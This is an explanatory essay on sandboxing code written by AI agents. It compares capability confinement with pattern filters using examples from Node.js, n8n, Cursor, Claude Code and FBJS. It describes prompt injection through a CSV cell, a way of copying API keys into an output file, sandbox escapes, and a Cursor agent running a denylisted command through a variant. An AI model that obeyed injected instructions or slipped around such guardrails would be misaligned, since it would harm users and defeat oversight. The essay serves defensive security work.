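# Object-capability confinement and pattern filtering for code written by AI agents

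## Agent-written code and the authority it runs with

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop in which the model outputs a request for an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text. Increasingly, the action is a program that the software runs before anyone has read it. Developers therefore have to limit what the program can do, and there are two broad ways to do so. A pattern filter checks the code's text or structure before it runs and rejects code that breaks a rule. Object-capability confinement lets the code run, but the code can act only through the objects it has been given.

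Object-capability confinement and pattern filtering are both older than AI agents. Web developers worked on them in the late 2000s, when pages began to mix scripts from parties that did not trust one another. Those scripts were written in JavaScript, so there is a long public record of JavaScript sandboxes. Some successfully confined the code they ran, but many failed.

### Why agents write programs

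The older way for a model to act is the tool call. A developer describes some functions to the model, and the model replies in JSON, a plain-text data format, with the name of one function and its arguments. The agent's software runs the function and returns the result to the model. This works well for one or two calls but becomes inefficient with many, because every result passes through the model even when the model only copies it into the next call.

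The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* estimates that moving the transcript of a two-hour meeting from one service to another can use an extra 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and developers pay for. In another example, token use falls from 150,000 to 2,000 when the model loads only the tool descriptions it needs and writes code that calls those tools. A program can also filter a 10,000-row spreadsheet and show the model only five rows.

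Researchers first gave models Python to do arithmetic, and later to take actions. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) traces this development from the early systems to CodeAct, a 2024 design that replaces JSON calls with executable Python, and then to products from Anthropic and Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Codemode* gives the model only one tool, which is for writing code. In *Code Mode*, Cloudflare engineers Varda and Pai suggest that models do better writing code than making tool calls because they have seen code from millions of real projects but only a small, contrived set of tool calls.

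Measured results for calling tools through code are mixed. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 309 tasks from a standard benchmark, once with JSON calls and once with Python scripts. Scripts matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models, and they led by 18.8 percentage points on chains of twelve or more dependent calls. On two categories of tasks with several independent calls, scripts did worse by an average of 14.1 points, partly because three of the older models kept writing malformed line breaks. The test functions were dummies that returned their own arguments, so the results show whether a model can express the right calls in code but not much about how it handles real data. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* documentation reports similarly mixed results for the company's own product. On a benchmark with 75 tools, code cut billed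 input tokens by about 38 percent with no change in accuracy. On a benchmark of short tasks, with one or two calls per turn, scores stayed level and costs rose by about 8 percent.

The case for code is largely about cost and scale, and it is a good one for big jobs. The new problem is that a program can do whatever the software running it allows, while a tool call can do only what a function on the developer's list does. Anthropic therefore warns that agent-written code needs "a secure execution environment with appropriate sandboxing, resource limits, and monitoring". A person could instead approve each program, but *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that people tire of such requests and tend to ignore them.

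### What a program can do in Node.js

One small job will serve as the example from here on. An agent must read the CSV files in one folder (CSV is a plain-text format for tables, one row to a line) and write one summary file. The machine also holds API keys, secret strings that let whoever has them use an online service in the owner's name, and it has a network connection. The agent might write this:

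```js
import { readdir, readFile, writeFile } from "node:fs/promises";

let total = 0;
for (const name of await readdir("sales")) {
  const text = await readFile(`sales/${name}`, "utf8");
  for (const line of text.trim().split("\n").slice(1)) {
    total += Number(line.split(",")[2]);
  }
}
await writeFile("summary.txt", `Total: ${total}\n`);
```

The program only adds up the third column of every file in `sales`, but Node.js, the usual software for running JavaScript outside a browser, gives it far more access than the job needs. The three file functions in the first line also accept any other path. Node.js' *Global objects* page lists what every piece of code can use without importing anything, including `fetch`, which sends requests over the network, and `process`, which represents the running program. According to Node.js' *Environment Variables* page, an object attached to `process`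 comes already filled with the user's environment variables. These are named settings that programs inherit from the user's session, and developers often keep API keys in them.

| Resource | What the job needs | What the program has by default |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read one folder, write one file | Every file that the user's account can read or write |
| Network | Nothing | Requests to any address |
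| Environment variables | Nothing | All of them, with any API keys they contain |
| Other programs | Nothing | The power to start whatever the user can start |

Under the Node.js *Security* policy, the maintainers trust all code that a user asks Node.js to run, and that code "inherits all the privileges of the execution user". An attack that requires a malicious package does not count as a vulnerability in Node.js. This policy is reasonable for developers running their own programs, but it fits much less well when a model has just written the program.

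Cutting the network connection would help, but a program that can read the keys can still write them into `summary.txt`. The owner may then email that file to someone, or the agent may read it back and send its contents to the company that runs the model.

### Authority and capabilities

Security researchers call the trusted program that runs a sandbox *host code* and the untrusted program inside it *guest code*. In the example, the agent's software is the host and the short script is the guest.

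The *authority* of a piece of code is the set of effects it can cause, directly or through other objects it can reach. Van Cutsem's KU Leuven lecture *Designing “least-authority” JavaScript apps* describes an application that hands a message log to two untrusted modules. The log object holds a reference to the file system, but the modules do not. Either module can still cause a write to the disk by using the log to record a message, so that write is part of the module's authority. If the log works correctly, the module cannot cause any other write to the disk.

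*Ambient authority* is authority that code can use merely by naming a resource, because the surrounding environment supplies the permission. To read a file, for example, a program passes the operating system a file name, which is only text and carries no permission. The operating system decides whether to allow the read based on which user started the program. The script's call to `readFile` succeeds on `sales/march.csv` because the user may read that file, and it would succeed on the file with the keys for the same reason. The script has no way to specify that the user's permissions should be used only for the sales figures.

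A *capability* is an unforgeable reference that both designates an object and gives the right to use it, whereas a file name only designates one. Suppose the host opened the `sales` folder and gave the script one object that can only list and read its contents, and another that can only write the summary. Those objects would be capabilities, and if the script had nothing else, no string it could write would give it access to the keys. In the *object-capability model*, code can affect only the objects it holds references to, and it can obtain references in only a few permitted ways.

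*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) rejects as myths two beliefs that bear directly on agents. The first is that capabilities are formally equivalent to access control lists, the tables of who may use what. The second is that capability systems cannot enforce confinement.

### Objects, prototypes and the global scope

Whether JavaScript can support this model depends on a few features of the language. Most of what a JavaScript program handles is an object, a bundle of named properties whose values may be numbers, text, functions or other objects. Functions are objects too. A variable holds a reference to an object, not the object itself, so two variables can refer to the same object, and a change made through one is visible through the other. A program cannot create a reference from a number or text.

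Most objects also have a link to another object, their *prototype*. When a program reads a property that an object lacks, JavaScript looks in the object's prototype, then in the prototype's prototype, and so on up the chain. Every array gets its `push` method from one shared object, `Array.prototype`, whose own prototype is `Object.prototype`. Objects built into the language like these are called *intrinsics*. They also include the function constructors, which turn text into runnable code.

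Intrinsics cause much of the trouble in later sections, for two reasons. First, any code can change them by default, and the change affects all code that shares them. In Van Cutsem's example, a rogue module replaces the shared `push` method, and arrays throughout the application stop working as expected. Second, an object brings its prototype chain with it, so a host that gives the guest a seemingly harmless empty object can also give it a path to the host's own intrinsics. *Sanddriller* (AlHamdan and Staicu, 2023) uses the term *foreign reference* for a reference inside a sandbox that lets the guest reach host objects the sandbox should have kept from it.

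The *global scope* is the set of names that code can use without declaring or importing them. It contains the intrinsics and, in Node.js, names such as `fetch` and `process`. Much of a script's ambient authority comes from these names, and most of the rest comes from its ability to import modules, such as the one for file access.

According to Van Cutsem, JavaScript makes references unforgeable and lets a function hide a reference in a private variable. For confinement, the developer also has to ensure that modules share no state that any of them can change, that the objects they receive can't be tampered with, and that no powerful globals are available at the start.

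### Four goals for a sandbox

AlHamdan and Staicu drew up four security goals from a study of existing JavaScript sandboxes.

- The guest should cause no side effects in the host's runtime. If guest code deletes the built-in JSON parser, the parser should vanish inside the sandbox and go on working outside it.
- The guest should have no access to privileged operations, such as loading the modules that read files or start programs. The exceptions are *endowments*, the objects and functions that the host deliberately gives it.
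- The guest should not be able to block the host. Node.js runs host and guest on a single thread unless someone arranges otherwise, so an endless loop in one stops both.
- The guest should not be able to crash the host, for instance by using up all the memory.

Most lightweight sandboxes pursue only some of these goals and don't try to stop code from blocking or crashing the process. That may be tolerable for the CSV job, since a stolen key can do far more harm than a frozen process.

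The list also has a gap, because it covers which operations the guest can perform but not where information goes afterwards. If the host had given the script read access to the whole disk, the script could copy the keys into the summary without violating any of the four goals. Odersky and colleagues make the general point that an agent can read a secret in one step and send it out in a later one, with permission for both steps.

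### Careless, steered and adversarial guests

Odersky and colleagues attribute the harm that agents do with their tools to misalignment (a model pursuing ends its developers did not intend), prompt injection, hallucination and simple error. Someone building a barrier to confine an agent's code can sort these causes by how hard the agent tries to get past it.

A careless guest just makes mistakes, such as overwriting `march.csv` with the summary because the model got a path wrong. These mistakes aren't attempts to get past a barrier, so a barrier across the ordinary routes to files and the network will stop most of them, even if it has holes that a determined attacker could find. Node.js provides such a barrier with its optional `--permission` flag, which denies access to files, the network and other programs unless the user grants it. Node.js' *Permissions* page describes this as a "seat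 belt" for trusted code and warns that malicious code can bypass it.

A steered guest is code written by a model under the influence of someone else's instructions, which reach the model through *prompt injection*. Before it can write the script, the model probably has to read a few rows to learn what the columns are, and one cell might contain a sentence telling it to add the contents of a settings file to the summary. The model then writes working code that serves the attacker. That code need not look strange, because the job already consists of reading files and writing the result. The owner is protected because the script has no authority beyond what the job requires. Odersky and colleagues claim only that, in their system, injected text can still influence the agent but the resulting code cannot use capabilities that the agent does not have. The strength of a steered guest's attacks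 on the sandbox depends on the attacker, who may know which sandbox the host uses and tailor the injected text to it.

An adversarial guest deliberately tries to escape. AlHamdan and Staicu assume such a guest throughout their work, and Odersky and colleagues go further by assuming that the cloud-hosted model itself may be helping the attacker. A barrier against such a guest has to hold for every possible program, including ones that use obscure language features, so a good record on normal code is very weak evidence that it will hold. The guest may also get many attempts and use the error message from each one to refine the next. Containment depends on the *trusted computing base*, which is everything that must work correctly for it to hold. For Odersky and colleagues, that includes a compiler, a library and the runtime beneath them. For a sandbox inside Node.js, it includes the JavaScript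 engine, where a single bug can be enough to allow an escape.

The host usually cannot distinguish code written by a careless model from code written by a model that someone has steered. The same model, given the same job, may be careless on one run and steered on another, depending on what somebody has put in the folder it works in.

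## What a pattern filter can decide about code

A host that cannot determine what influenced a program can still inspect the program before running it. A pattern filter automates this inspection and can work on the program's text, tokens or syntax tree.

### Text, tokens and syntax trees

The simplest filter searches the raw text. To keep the CSV script off the network, a developer might reject every program that contains the word `fetch`. That rule also rejects a harmless program with the comment "fetch the March rows", because the search doesn't distinguish comments from code.

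A token filter first splits the text into names, numbers, strings and punctuation, so it can skip comments and ignore spacing. A syntax tree filter also works out how the tokens fit together, for example which name is a function and which values the program passes to it. It can forbid calls to `fetch` and still allow an object with a property of that name. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) describe two common tools of this sort in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*. Bandit runs security checks on the syntax tree of a Python program, and Semgrep applies rules that follow the syntax of the source code.

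A filter also needs a policy for code that its author did not think of. A *denylist* accepts everything except what it lists, which for the CSV job might be `fetch`, `process` and the module that starts other programs. An *allowlist* accepts only what it lists, which might be three file functions, loops, arithmetic and a few string methods. If the author forgets something, an allowlist blocks a harmless program and somebody complains, whereas a denylist lets a harmful program through, possibly without anyone noticing.

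A filter is *sound* if every program it accepts is harmless, and *complete* if it accepts every harmless program.

### The case against denylists

The argument that a denylist cannot contain hostile JavaScript has four premises.

1. The host cares about behaviour. The owner of the API keys wants them to stay on the machine, whatever words the program uses.
2. JavaScript lets a programmer write one behaviour in unboundedly many ways. The expressions `row.total` and `row["to" + "tal"]` read the same property, and a program could just as well take the name from a cell in the CSV file.
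3. A denylist accepts what it does not recognise.
4. The routes to a powerful object multiply as the language grows, because new syntax and new built-in methods bring new ways to reach old objects.

Someone who wants a particular behaviour can therefore keep rewriting the program until no rule matches. The filter's author can add a rule for each rewrite only after learning of it.

The first premise is hard to dispute and the third is the definition of a denylist, so the argument depends on the other two. On the second, Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly conclude in *Run-Time Enforcement of Secure JavaScript Subsets* that determining which property names a piece of JavaScript may access is intractable in general, because a program can build the names from strings as it runs. Some accesses don't appear in the text at all. For example, when a program joins an object to a string, JavaScript calls the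 object's `toString` method even if the program never mentions it.

A developer can weaken the second premise by banning the construct, in this case every property name in square brackets. That rule would reject the CSV script, which picks out the third column with `line.split(",")[2]`. A narrower ban could allow brackets around a plain number. After enough such bans and exceptions, the developer has defined a subset of JavaScript, and Maffeis and colleagues prove that a syntactic check can be sound for some subsets.

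The fourth premise is a historical claim. Maffeis and colleagues could list every property name that JavaScript accesses implicitly, but only for software that follows the third edition of the language standard, and they note that browsers' own extensions may add more. The security record of n8n, discussed below, also supports the premise.

The argument therefore works against denylists over the whole language when the guest is hostile. It doesn't rule out allowlists or restricted languages. It is also much weaker when the guest is merely careless, because then nobody is searching for a rewrite that gets past the filter.

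### What Rice's theorem rules out

People often argue against filters by citing a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Let φ(*p*) be the function that a program *p* computes. The function may be partial, meaning that *p* can run forever on some inputs. Let *C* be the set of all partial computable functions that have a given property. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program *p*, whether φ(*p*) belongs to *C*, unless *C* is empty or contains all partial computable functions.

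The same reasoning covers network requests and file writes, although they are effects and not strictly part of the function a program computes. Suppose a checker could always decide whether a program will ever send a network request. If we add a request after the last step of any program that only calculates, the new program sends the request exactly when the calculation finishes. The checker could therefore decide whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

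The theorem rules out a filter that is both sound and complete for a property of this kind, but a filter can still be sound if it also rejects some harmless programs. A filter that rejects every program is sound but useless. More useful sound filters include the subsets of Maffeis and colleagues and the type checking that Odersky and colleagues use, which rejects code before it runs if the compiler cannot establish that the code keeps to its capabilities.

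The theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs, so anyone can still establish what the CSV script does by reading it. Properties of the text, such as whether it contains `fetch`, are easy to decide. It is also easy to decide whether a program finishes within a million steps on a given input, because the host can run it and count the steps. A host that intercepts a network request when the program makes it does not need to predict the request.

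Real computers have finite memory, so checking every state of a program is possible in principle. For any ordinary program, this would take far too long to be useful to someone writing a filter.

### What happens over many tries

Developers who rely on a filter to catch nearly everything, accepting that it will miss some programs, get less protection than they might expect when the guest can try again. If a filter stops 99 percent of hostile programs and each try is independent, the chance that it stops 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 percent.

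| Tries | Filter stops 99% | Filter stops 99.9% | Filter stops 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

A coding agent can easily make a hundred attempts. Agents normally respond to an error by trying something else, and some products are designed to use this behavior. In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, a second model called a classifier can review the agent's actions. According to Cursor, the agent can try another approach when the classifier blocks an action.

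Repeated tries against a filter are not independent. A filter gives the same verdict on the same text every time, so resubmitting a rejected program achieves nothing, and one model's rewrites tend to resemble each other. In the extreme case, if 1 percent of attackers know a trick that works and the rest will never find one, the average chance of success is 1 percent after one try and still 1 percent after a hundred. If each attacker has a fixed success rate per try and those rates average 1 percent, the overall chance of success over 100 tries is at most 63 percent. Uneven rates lower that chance, because doubling an attacker's rate from 1 to 2 percent raises the chance of at least one success only from 63 to 87 percent.

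Error messages, by contrast, raise the guest's odds by helping it refine each try. Reuse matters even more, because a program that gets through once will get through every time until someone changes the rule, and it will also get through on every other machine with the same filter. Later attackers may need only a copy of it. The independent model leaves this out. In that model, a guest that has just got through still has only a 1 percent chance next time.

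The 99 percent figure also depends on the sample of programs used to measure it, and an attacker can write programs unlike any in that sample.

### What filters are good for

Filters are fast. Meta's CodeShield scans code written by language models with Semgrep rules and regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. According to Meta's documentation, a first scan takes less than 100 milliseconds and is enough for about 90 percent of inputs. The rest go to a slower scan that averages about 300 milliseconds. Filters are also easy to read, so a user can understand a rule that blocks `rm`, the command that deletes files, without knowing anything about prototypes or compilers.

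Pattern filters also catch accidents. In *Is Cursor Agent denylist not on settings UI now?*, a thread on the Cursor editor's forum, one user wants the agent to ask every time before it deletes or formats anything, but to run harmless commands such as `ls` freely. Another worries that the agent can now delete files without asking. Neither user describes an attack. A denylist with a dozen entries is worth having for accidents, because an agent that is about to delete a folder by mistake will usually use the standard command.

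A filter's findings can also help a model write better code. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep after every line a model wrote, and when the tool raised an alert, they removed the flagged code and added the alert to the prompt. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of programs that were both working and secure rose from 52.5 to 64.4 percent, and the model produced 1.7 times its usual output. The tasks were chosen because analyzers raise alerts on typical solutions to them, which is the most favourable setting for the method.

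On a second set of tasks, where many weaknesses have no telltale syntax, Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6 percent of the programs that worked but were insecure. On a third set, the tool flagged a network setting that the task required. In 79 of 83 cases the models removed the setting and broke the program, although they were prompted to put the task first. Lunghi and colleagues also found that clean scans are a poor measure of security. In all 12 comparisons on the favourable tasks, the methods that used an analyzer significantly raised the share of working programs with no alerts, but a separate judge of security confirmed a significant gain in only two.

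### How much CodeShield catches

CodeShield gets its findings from Meta's Insecure Code Detector library, according to a copy of its README on the code-hosting site OpenI. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, measured the detector's accuracy when it had about 189 rules for eight languages. They labelled 50 model-written samples per language by hand and compared the labels with the detector's results. Of the samples the detector flagged, 96 percent were insecure (its precision), and it flagged 79 percent of all the insecure samples (its recall).

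The recall figure is probably too high, because Bhatt and colleagues built their test prompts from open-source code that the same detector had already flagged. The samples therefore came from the areas its rules cover best. They considered the detector accurate enough to estimate a model's general tendency to write insecure code, which is easier than blocking each insecure program.

The bigger limitation for a host is that the detector looks for insecure code, which contains a weakness that someone else might exploit later, such as a database query that an outsider can tamper with. A script that copies API keys into a summary file may contain no such weakness and still do what an attacker wants. Meta also lists malicious code from prompt injection among the risks CodeShield addresses, but in combination with other scanners. The 79 percent figure does not measure performance against code written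 to get past the rules. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) places CodeShield beside two other guardrails, one that detects attempts to manipulate the model and one that audits the agent's reasoning. Meta uses the combination in production as "a final layer of defense".

### Allowlists of modules in smolagents

Hugging Face's smolagents is a library for agents that act by writing Python. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* describes the library's local executor, which parses the agent's code into a syntax tree and carries out the tree one operation at a time. The executor raises an error at any operation its makers have not defined, permits only listed imports, and caps the number of operations. It is part filter and part interpreter. Because it works from an allowlist, the third premise of the case against denylists does not apply to it.

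Attackers could still use approved modules and functions in version 1.14.0 to run any code on the host, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. GitLab's advisory database lists version 1.17.0 as the fix. Hugging Face's documentation had already described the general weakness, which is that an innocent-looking package can hold a reference to a dangerous one. Because code gains authority through references, approving one module by name can amount to approving everything reachable from it. Node.js sandboxes that relied on lists of permitted modules, such as vm2, have had gaps as well.

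Hugging Face wrote that it had used the executor in many settings "without ever observing any damage to the environment". That is decent evidence that the executor prevents damage by careless models, but very little evidence that it would stop a hostile one. Hugging Face acknowledged on the same page that the executor was not fully secure. Its *Python code executors* page now states that the executor "is not a security sandbox" and recommends a remote machine or container for untrusted code.

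### Repeated repairs in n8n

n8n is a platform for automating work across applications, and its users can put short JavaScript expressions into the settings of a workflow. SC Media's *Two n8n sandbox escape vulnerabilities allow RCE* describes its protection as a sandbox based on the syntax tree. What followed is a good test of whether a filter's author can catch up by adding rules.

In December 2025 n8n patched a flaw that let expressions escape. According to Rapid7 (2025), the fix introduced "additional safeguards to restrict expression evaluation". In January 2026 the security company JFrog disclosed another escape, with a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25049* (2026) reported on 4 February that people had found more exploits since the December fix, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-27577* (2026) reported the same three weeks later. In all the GitLab entries, the attacker needs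 an account with permission to edit workflows, which limits who could use the flaws but doesn't make the filter more reliable.

Two further cases closely match the premises. NVD's *CVE-2026-65591 Detail* describes how to bypass the part of n8n's check that handles computed property names. GitLab's *GHSA-gv7g-jm28-cr3m* (July 2026) describes an escape using arrow functions, a shorter function syntax added to JavaScript in 2015.

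n8n has since stopped relying on the check. n8n's *Expression engine* documentation says that from version 2.35.0 the server by default runs expressions in an isolate, a separate instance of the JavaScript engine, and that the company plans to remove the older method. An optional setting lets the server evaluate simple expressions directly if they use only a fixed set of operations, such as reading a field or comparing two values. This is an allowlist with a sensible fallback, because an expression outside the list goes to the configured engine, normally the isolate, and still runs.

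The isolate has also had at least one flaw. Corgea's *n8n* advisory describes an expression that could get a reference to one of the host's built-in objects and tamper with its prototype. The reported result was a denial of service, whereas the older flaws let attackers run commands on the host. n8n's separate check on Python code had a gap too. Running that code in its own container "significantly reduces" the impact, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-0863*.

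### Command lists in coding agents

Coding agents mostly filter shell commands, the lines of text that start programs. A denylist of these commands can fail even without an attacker. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a Cursor user had put `npm`, a tool that manages and runs JavaScript projects, on the denylist because the agent kept starting a server. The agent ran `npm` anyway, using an ordinary variant of the command that sets a variable at the start of the line. Nothing in that report suggests that anyone had steered the agent.

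Cursor then moved to allowlists. In *Executes commands without permission*, a forum report about a July 2025 version, a reply asks the user positron to check the allowlist because the denylist "is being deprecated". An allowlist depends on the parser that identifies each command, and Cursor's could also be bypassed. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54131 Detail*, before version 1.3 an attacker could hide an unapproved command inside an approved one because Cursor did not handle nested commands properly.

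Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, shows how much work careful matching takes. The software splits compound commands into parts, looks inside nested ones, and removes common wrappers before comparing them with rules. It applies deny rules first, then rules that require prompting the user, then allow rules. It also prompts the user about any command that it can't fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters. Prompting is a useful alternative to allowing or denying a command, as long as the user still reads the prompts. Anthropic still warns that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

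Command lists have a more basic problem with agents that write code. To run the CSV script, an agent might save it as `sum.js` and issue the command `node sum.js`. The filter checks only those two words, which would be the same if the script sent every API key to a stranger. A rule that approves `node` in general approves any JavaScript program, with all the authority Node.js gives it. Anthropic therefore discards existing rules that approve whole interpreters, such as Node.js or Python, when a user turns on Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with a classifier. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules is bound to have gaps.

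Other makers acknowledge similar limits. Cursor calls its allowlist and classifier "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". Docker describes its agent's restricted mode as a defence against unwanted tool calls and directs users who want real isolation to a sandbox. According to a University of Vermont guide, Claude Code checks permission rules inside its own process before a command runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox's file rules on the command and every program it starts, regardless of the command's text.

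## Restricted subsets of JavaScript

By 2009, some of the largest websites were placing JavaScript written by outside developers directly in their own pages. Facebook, which then reported 200 million active users, let anyone write an application and inserted its code into users' profile pages. A browser can isolate such code in an *iframe*, a separate page inside the page, but the application then has trouble interacting with anything outside its frame. Facebook instead accepted only programs written in FBJS, a restricted subset of JavaScript, and altered them before sending them to the browser.

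The designers of a restricted subset define a smaller language within JavaScript and try to establish what any program in it can do. This is more ambitious than the filters of n8n or Cursor, which look for dangerous programs among all those that JavaScript allows. For code in a web page, the subset mainly has to prevent access to the global object, which browsers call `window`. Through it, a program can reach the user's cookies, the network and the *DOM*, the tree of objects that represents the page.

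### Filtering, rewriting and wrapping

Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly, in *Isolating JavaScript with Filters, Rewriting, and Wrappers*, set out the three techniques that FBJS combined.

- *Filtering* rejects a program that contains a forbidden construct. It happens once, before the program runs, and has no effect on the speed or behaviour of the programs it accepts.
- *Rewriting* replaces a risky construct with a version that includes a run-time check. More programs get through, but they run more slowly, and they behave differently if a check fails.
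- *Wrapping* leaves the guest's code alone and puts guards around sensitive functions in its environment. Trusted code can go on using the originals, so only the guest pays for the checks.

The choice of treatment for each construct was based on a formal semantics of JavaScript, a set of rules that define exactly what each construct does. Under these rules, a program can name a property explicitly in only three ways, `x`, `e.x` and `e1[e2]`. Only two built-in functions turn text into code, and apart from the keyword `this`, only four built-in methods can return the global object.

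| Construct | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Names on the host's denylist | Filter | They refer to properties the host wants to protect |
| `eval`, `Function`, `constructor` | Filter | They run text as code, or lead to a function that does |
| Names that begin with `$` | Filter | The run-time checks keep their own data under such names |
| `e1[e2]` | Rewrite | The program works out the property name as it runs |
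| `this` | Rewrite | It can refer to the global object, and in that case becomes `null` |
| Most other variable names | Rewrite | A prefix for each application keeps its variables apart from everyone else's |
| `valueOf`, `sort`, `concat`, `reverse` | Wrap | They can return the global object |

Rewriting `e1[e2]` allows programs such as the CSV script, which a ban on square brackets would reject. The script's `line.split(",")[2]` becomes something like `line.split(",")[check(2)]`, where `check` returns a harmless name unchanged and replaces a forbidden one with the name of a useless property.

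The techniques also depend on each other. The filter cannot inspect property names that the program computes as it runs, so the run-time check has to cover them. The check keeps its denylist in a variable, which a guest could overwrite if the filter didn't reserve names that begin with `$`.

Maffeis and colleagues proved that their combination works. Let *B* be the set of denied property names, *P* any program that passes the filter, and *P′* its rewritten form. Let Acc(*H*, *P′*) be the set of property names that *P′* reads or writes when it runs in the prepared environment *H*. The theorem states that, for every *P*,

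Acc(*H*, *P′*) ∩ *B* = ∅

provided that *B* contains none of the names JavaScript accesses implicitly, such as `toString` and `length`. A second part states that two applications with different prefixes have no global variables in common, apart from a fixed list of built-in names.

Filtering alone can also be sound, but it restricts programs much more. Maffeis and colleagues describe two subsets that need no run-time checks. The first bars `eval`, all computed property names and loops over an object's properties. The second also bars `this` and the four methods in the last row of the table. Without computed names, programs can't read array elements in the natural way, and the researchers judged their filter-only language "far too restrictive" to replace FBJS.

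### ADsafe and Caja

Yahoo's ADsafe, written by Douglas Crockford, let websites put advertisers' code directly into their pages. It leaves the code unchanged and relies on JSLint, a JavaScript style checker, to check that the code stays within the permitted subset. According to its documentation, ADsafe bars `this`, `eval` and most global variables. It allows square brackets only around a literal or an expression that must produce a number, so `a[i]` fails and `a[+i]` passes, because the plus sign forces a number. The CSV script's `[2]` would also pass. For any other computed name, the advertiser has to call `ADSAFE.get(object, name)`, which checks the name at run time. FBJS uses the same check, but with ADsafe the advertiser has to insert it by hand.

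ADsafe let advertisements access the page only through a library of wrapped DOM objects. According to slides archived by Ecma International (2008), the body that publishes the JavaScript standard, it also denied them the date and random numbers, so that a person could review an advertisement and be confident that its behaviour would not change later.

Google's Caja was closer to the object-capability model. *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications*, by Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly, describes its core language, Cajita, in which each module becomes a function whose parameters are all the names that the module uses but doesn't define. The host has to pass a value for each parameter. In a Cajita version of the CSV script, `readFile` would be a parameter, and the host could supply a function that reads only the `sales` folder.

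Cajita code also cannot read or write a property directly. It has to go through two trusted functions, which by default allow only property names on a list of harmless ones. Cajita was so different from ordinary JavaScript that existing programs were hard to move to it, so Google added Valija, which is much closer to JavaScript. A compiler translates Valija into Cajita, but the translated code ran considerably more slowly. Google Sites and Google Docs used Caja to run scripts written by their users, and Caja later evolved into Hardened JavaScript.

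### Gaps that attempted proofs exposed

Maffeis and Taly tried to prove in *Language-Based Isolation of Untrusted JavaScript* that FBJS and ADsafe isolated guest code, but they could not because both systems had vulnerabilities.

In late 2008, two FBJS library functions could return the global object to a guest. A subtler flaw let a guest replace Facebook's run-time checks with its own functions. Facebook fixed both problems within 24 hours after they were reported. Safari followed the language standard and was vulnerable to both known variants of the second flaw, while Internet Explorer 7 departed from the standard and was vulnerable to neither. Because browsers can depart from the standard, an attack ruled out by a proof based on it may still work in a real browser, and an attack the standard allows may fail.

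ADsafe's problem came from the host page. If a page adds a method to a built-in prototype, every guest object inherits it, and the popular library prototype.js added one that ran text as code. ADsafe then prohibited host pages from adding methods that could breach its containment. The website's own developers have to follow this rule, and JSLint's check of the advertisement cannot detect violations in the host page.

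Maffeis and colleagues then found that FBJS's check on computed property names could test one value and let the program use another. Facebook's safeguard against this failed in Safari, and the company added a special case for that browser. The researchers pointed out that other browsers might have objects that defeat the same safeguard. Their own check converts the name to text once and uses the result, so it needs neither the safeguard nor the special case.

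Earlier research had concentrated on protecting the page from third-party applications, but protecting those applications from each other was harder because they share JavaScript's built-in objects. Maffeis and colleagues showed that FBJS applications could modify some of these objects. Two applications could use them to exchange data without Facebook's involvement, and a hostile application could break the whole sandbox by changing a built-in function that Facebook's own libraries called. In ADsafe, they found one library function that returned the global object, another that exposed raw DOM objects, and a third with the same kind of mismatch between the value tested and the value used. Crockford promptly fixed all three.

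In most of these cases the guest used only the permitted language. The faults were in the trusted functions it called and the objects it shared with others, so a proof about the guest's syntax would not have revealed them unless it also covered the library.

### Authority safety and capability safety

The 2010 paper by Maffeis and colleagues defines what a language must guarantee for a host to keep guest programs apart. Let auth(*H*, *u*) be an upper bound on what program *u* could read or write if started with memory in state *H*. Suppose Alice's program runs first and changes the memory from *H* to *K*, and Bob's program runs next. A language is *authority safe* if it meets two conditions.

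1. *Only connectivity begets connectivity.* If nothing that Alice's program does can influence Bob's authority, then auth(*K*, Bob) = auth(*H*, Bob).
2. *No authority amplification.* Otherwise, auth(*K*, Bob) ⊆ auth(*H*, Bob) ∪ auth(*H*, Alice) ∪ *N*, where *N* covers reads and writes of anything created while Alice's program ran.

In slides for *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications*, Taly explains why this helps. The host must ensure that Alice's authority in *H* does not overlap with Bob's authority in *K*. It can inspect *H*, but *K* depends on what Alice's program does. If Alice's and Bob's authorities don't overlap in *H*, the first condition guarantees that Bob's authority is the same in *K*, so the host only needs to check *H* for overlap before anything runs.

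*Capability safety* is a stricter property. Besides the two conditions above, it requires that all of a program's authority come from the capabilities it holds, and that a capability never give more authority than its holder could get by following references from it. Maffeis and colleagues proved that every capability-safe language is authority safe. They also proved that a version of their own JavaScript subset is authority safe, although it doesn't use capabilities. To do this, they had to make the built-in objects read-only.

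They then proved that the core of Cajita is capability safe. This was the first evidence of its kind for a JavaScript subset in industrial use, but it covers Cajita's design and not Google's code. The proof assumes that the two functions guarding property access behave correctly, and it leaves out the translation from Valija. By 2014 the Caja team had disclosed at least a dozen bugs in Google's implementation that violated the sandbox. An outside review had called the code "hard to review" because nothing recorded which rules the code relied on or where it enforced them.

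### Verifying ADsafe's code

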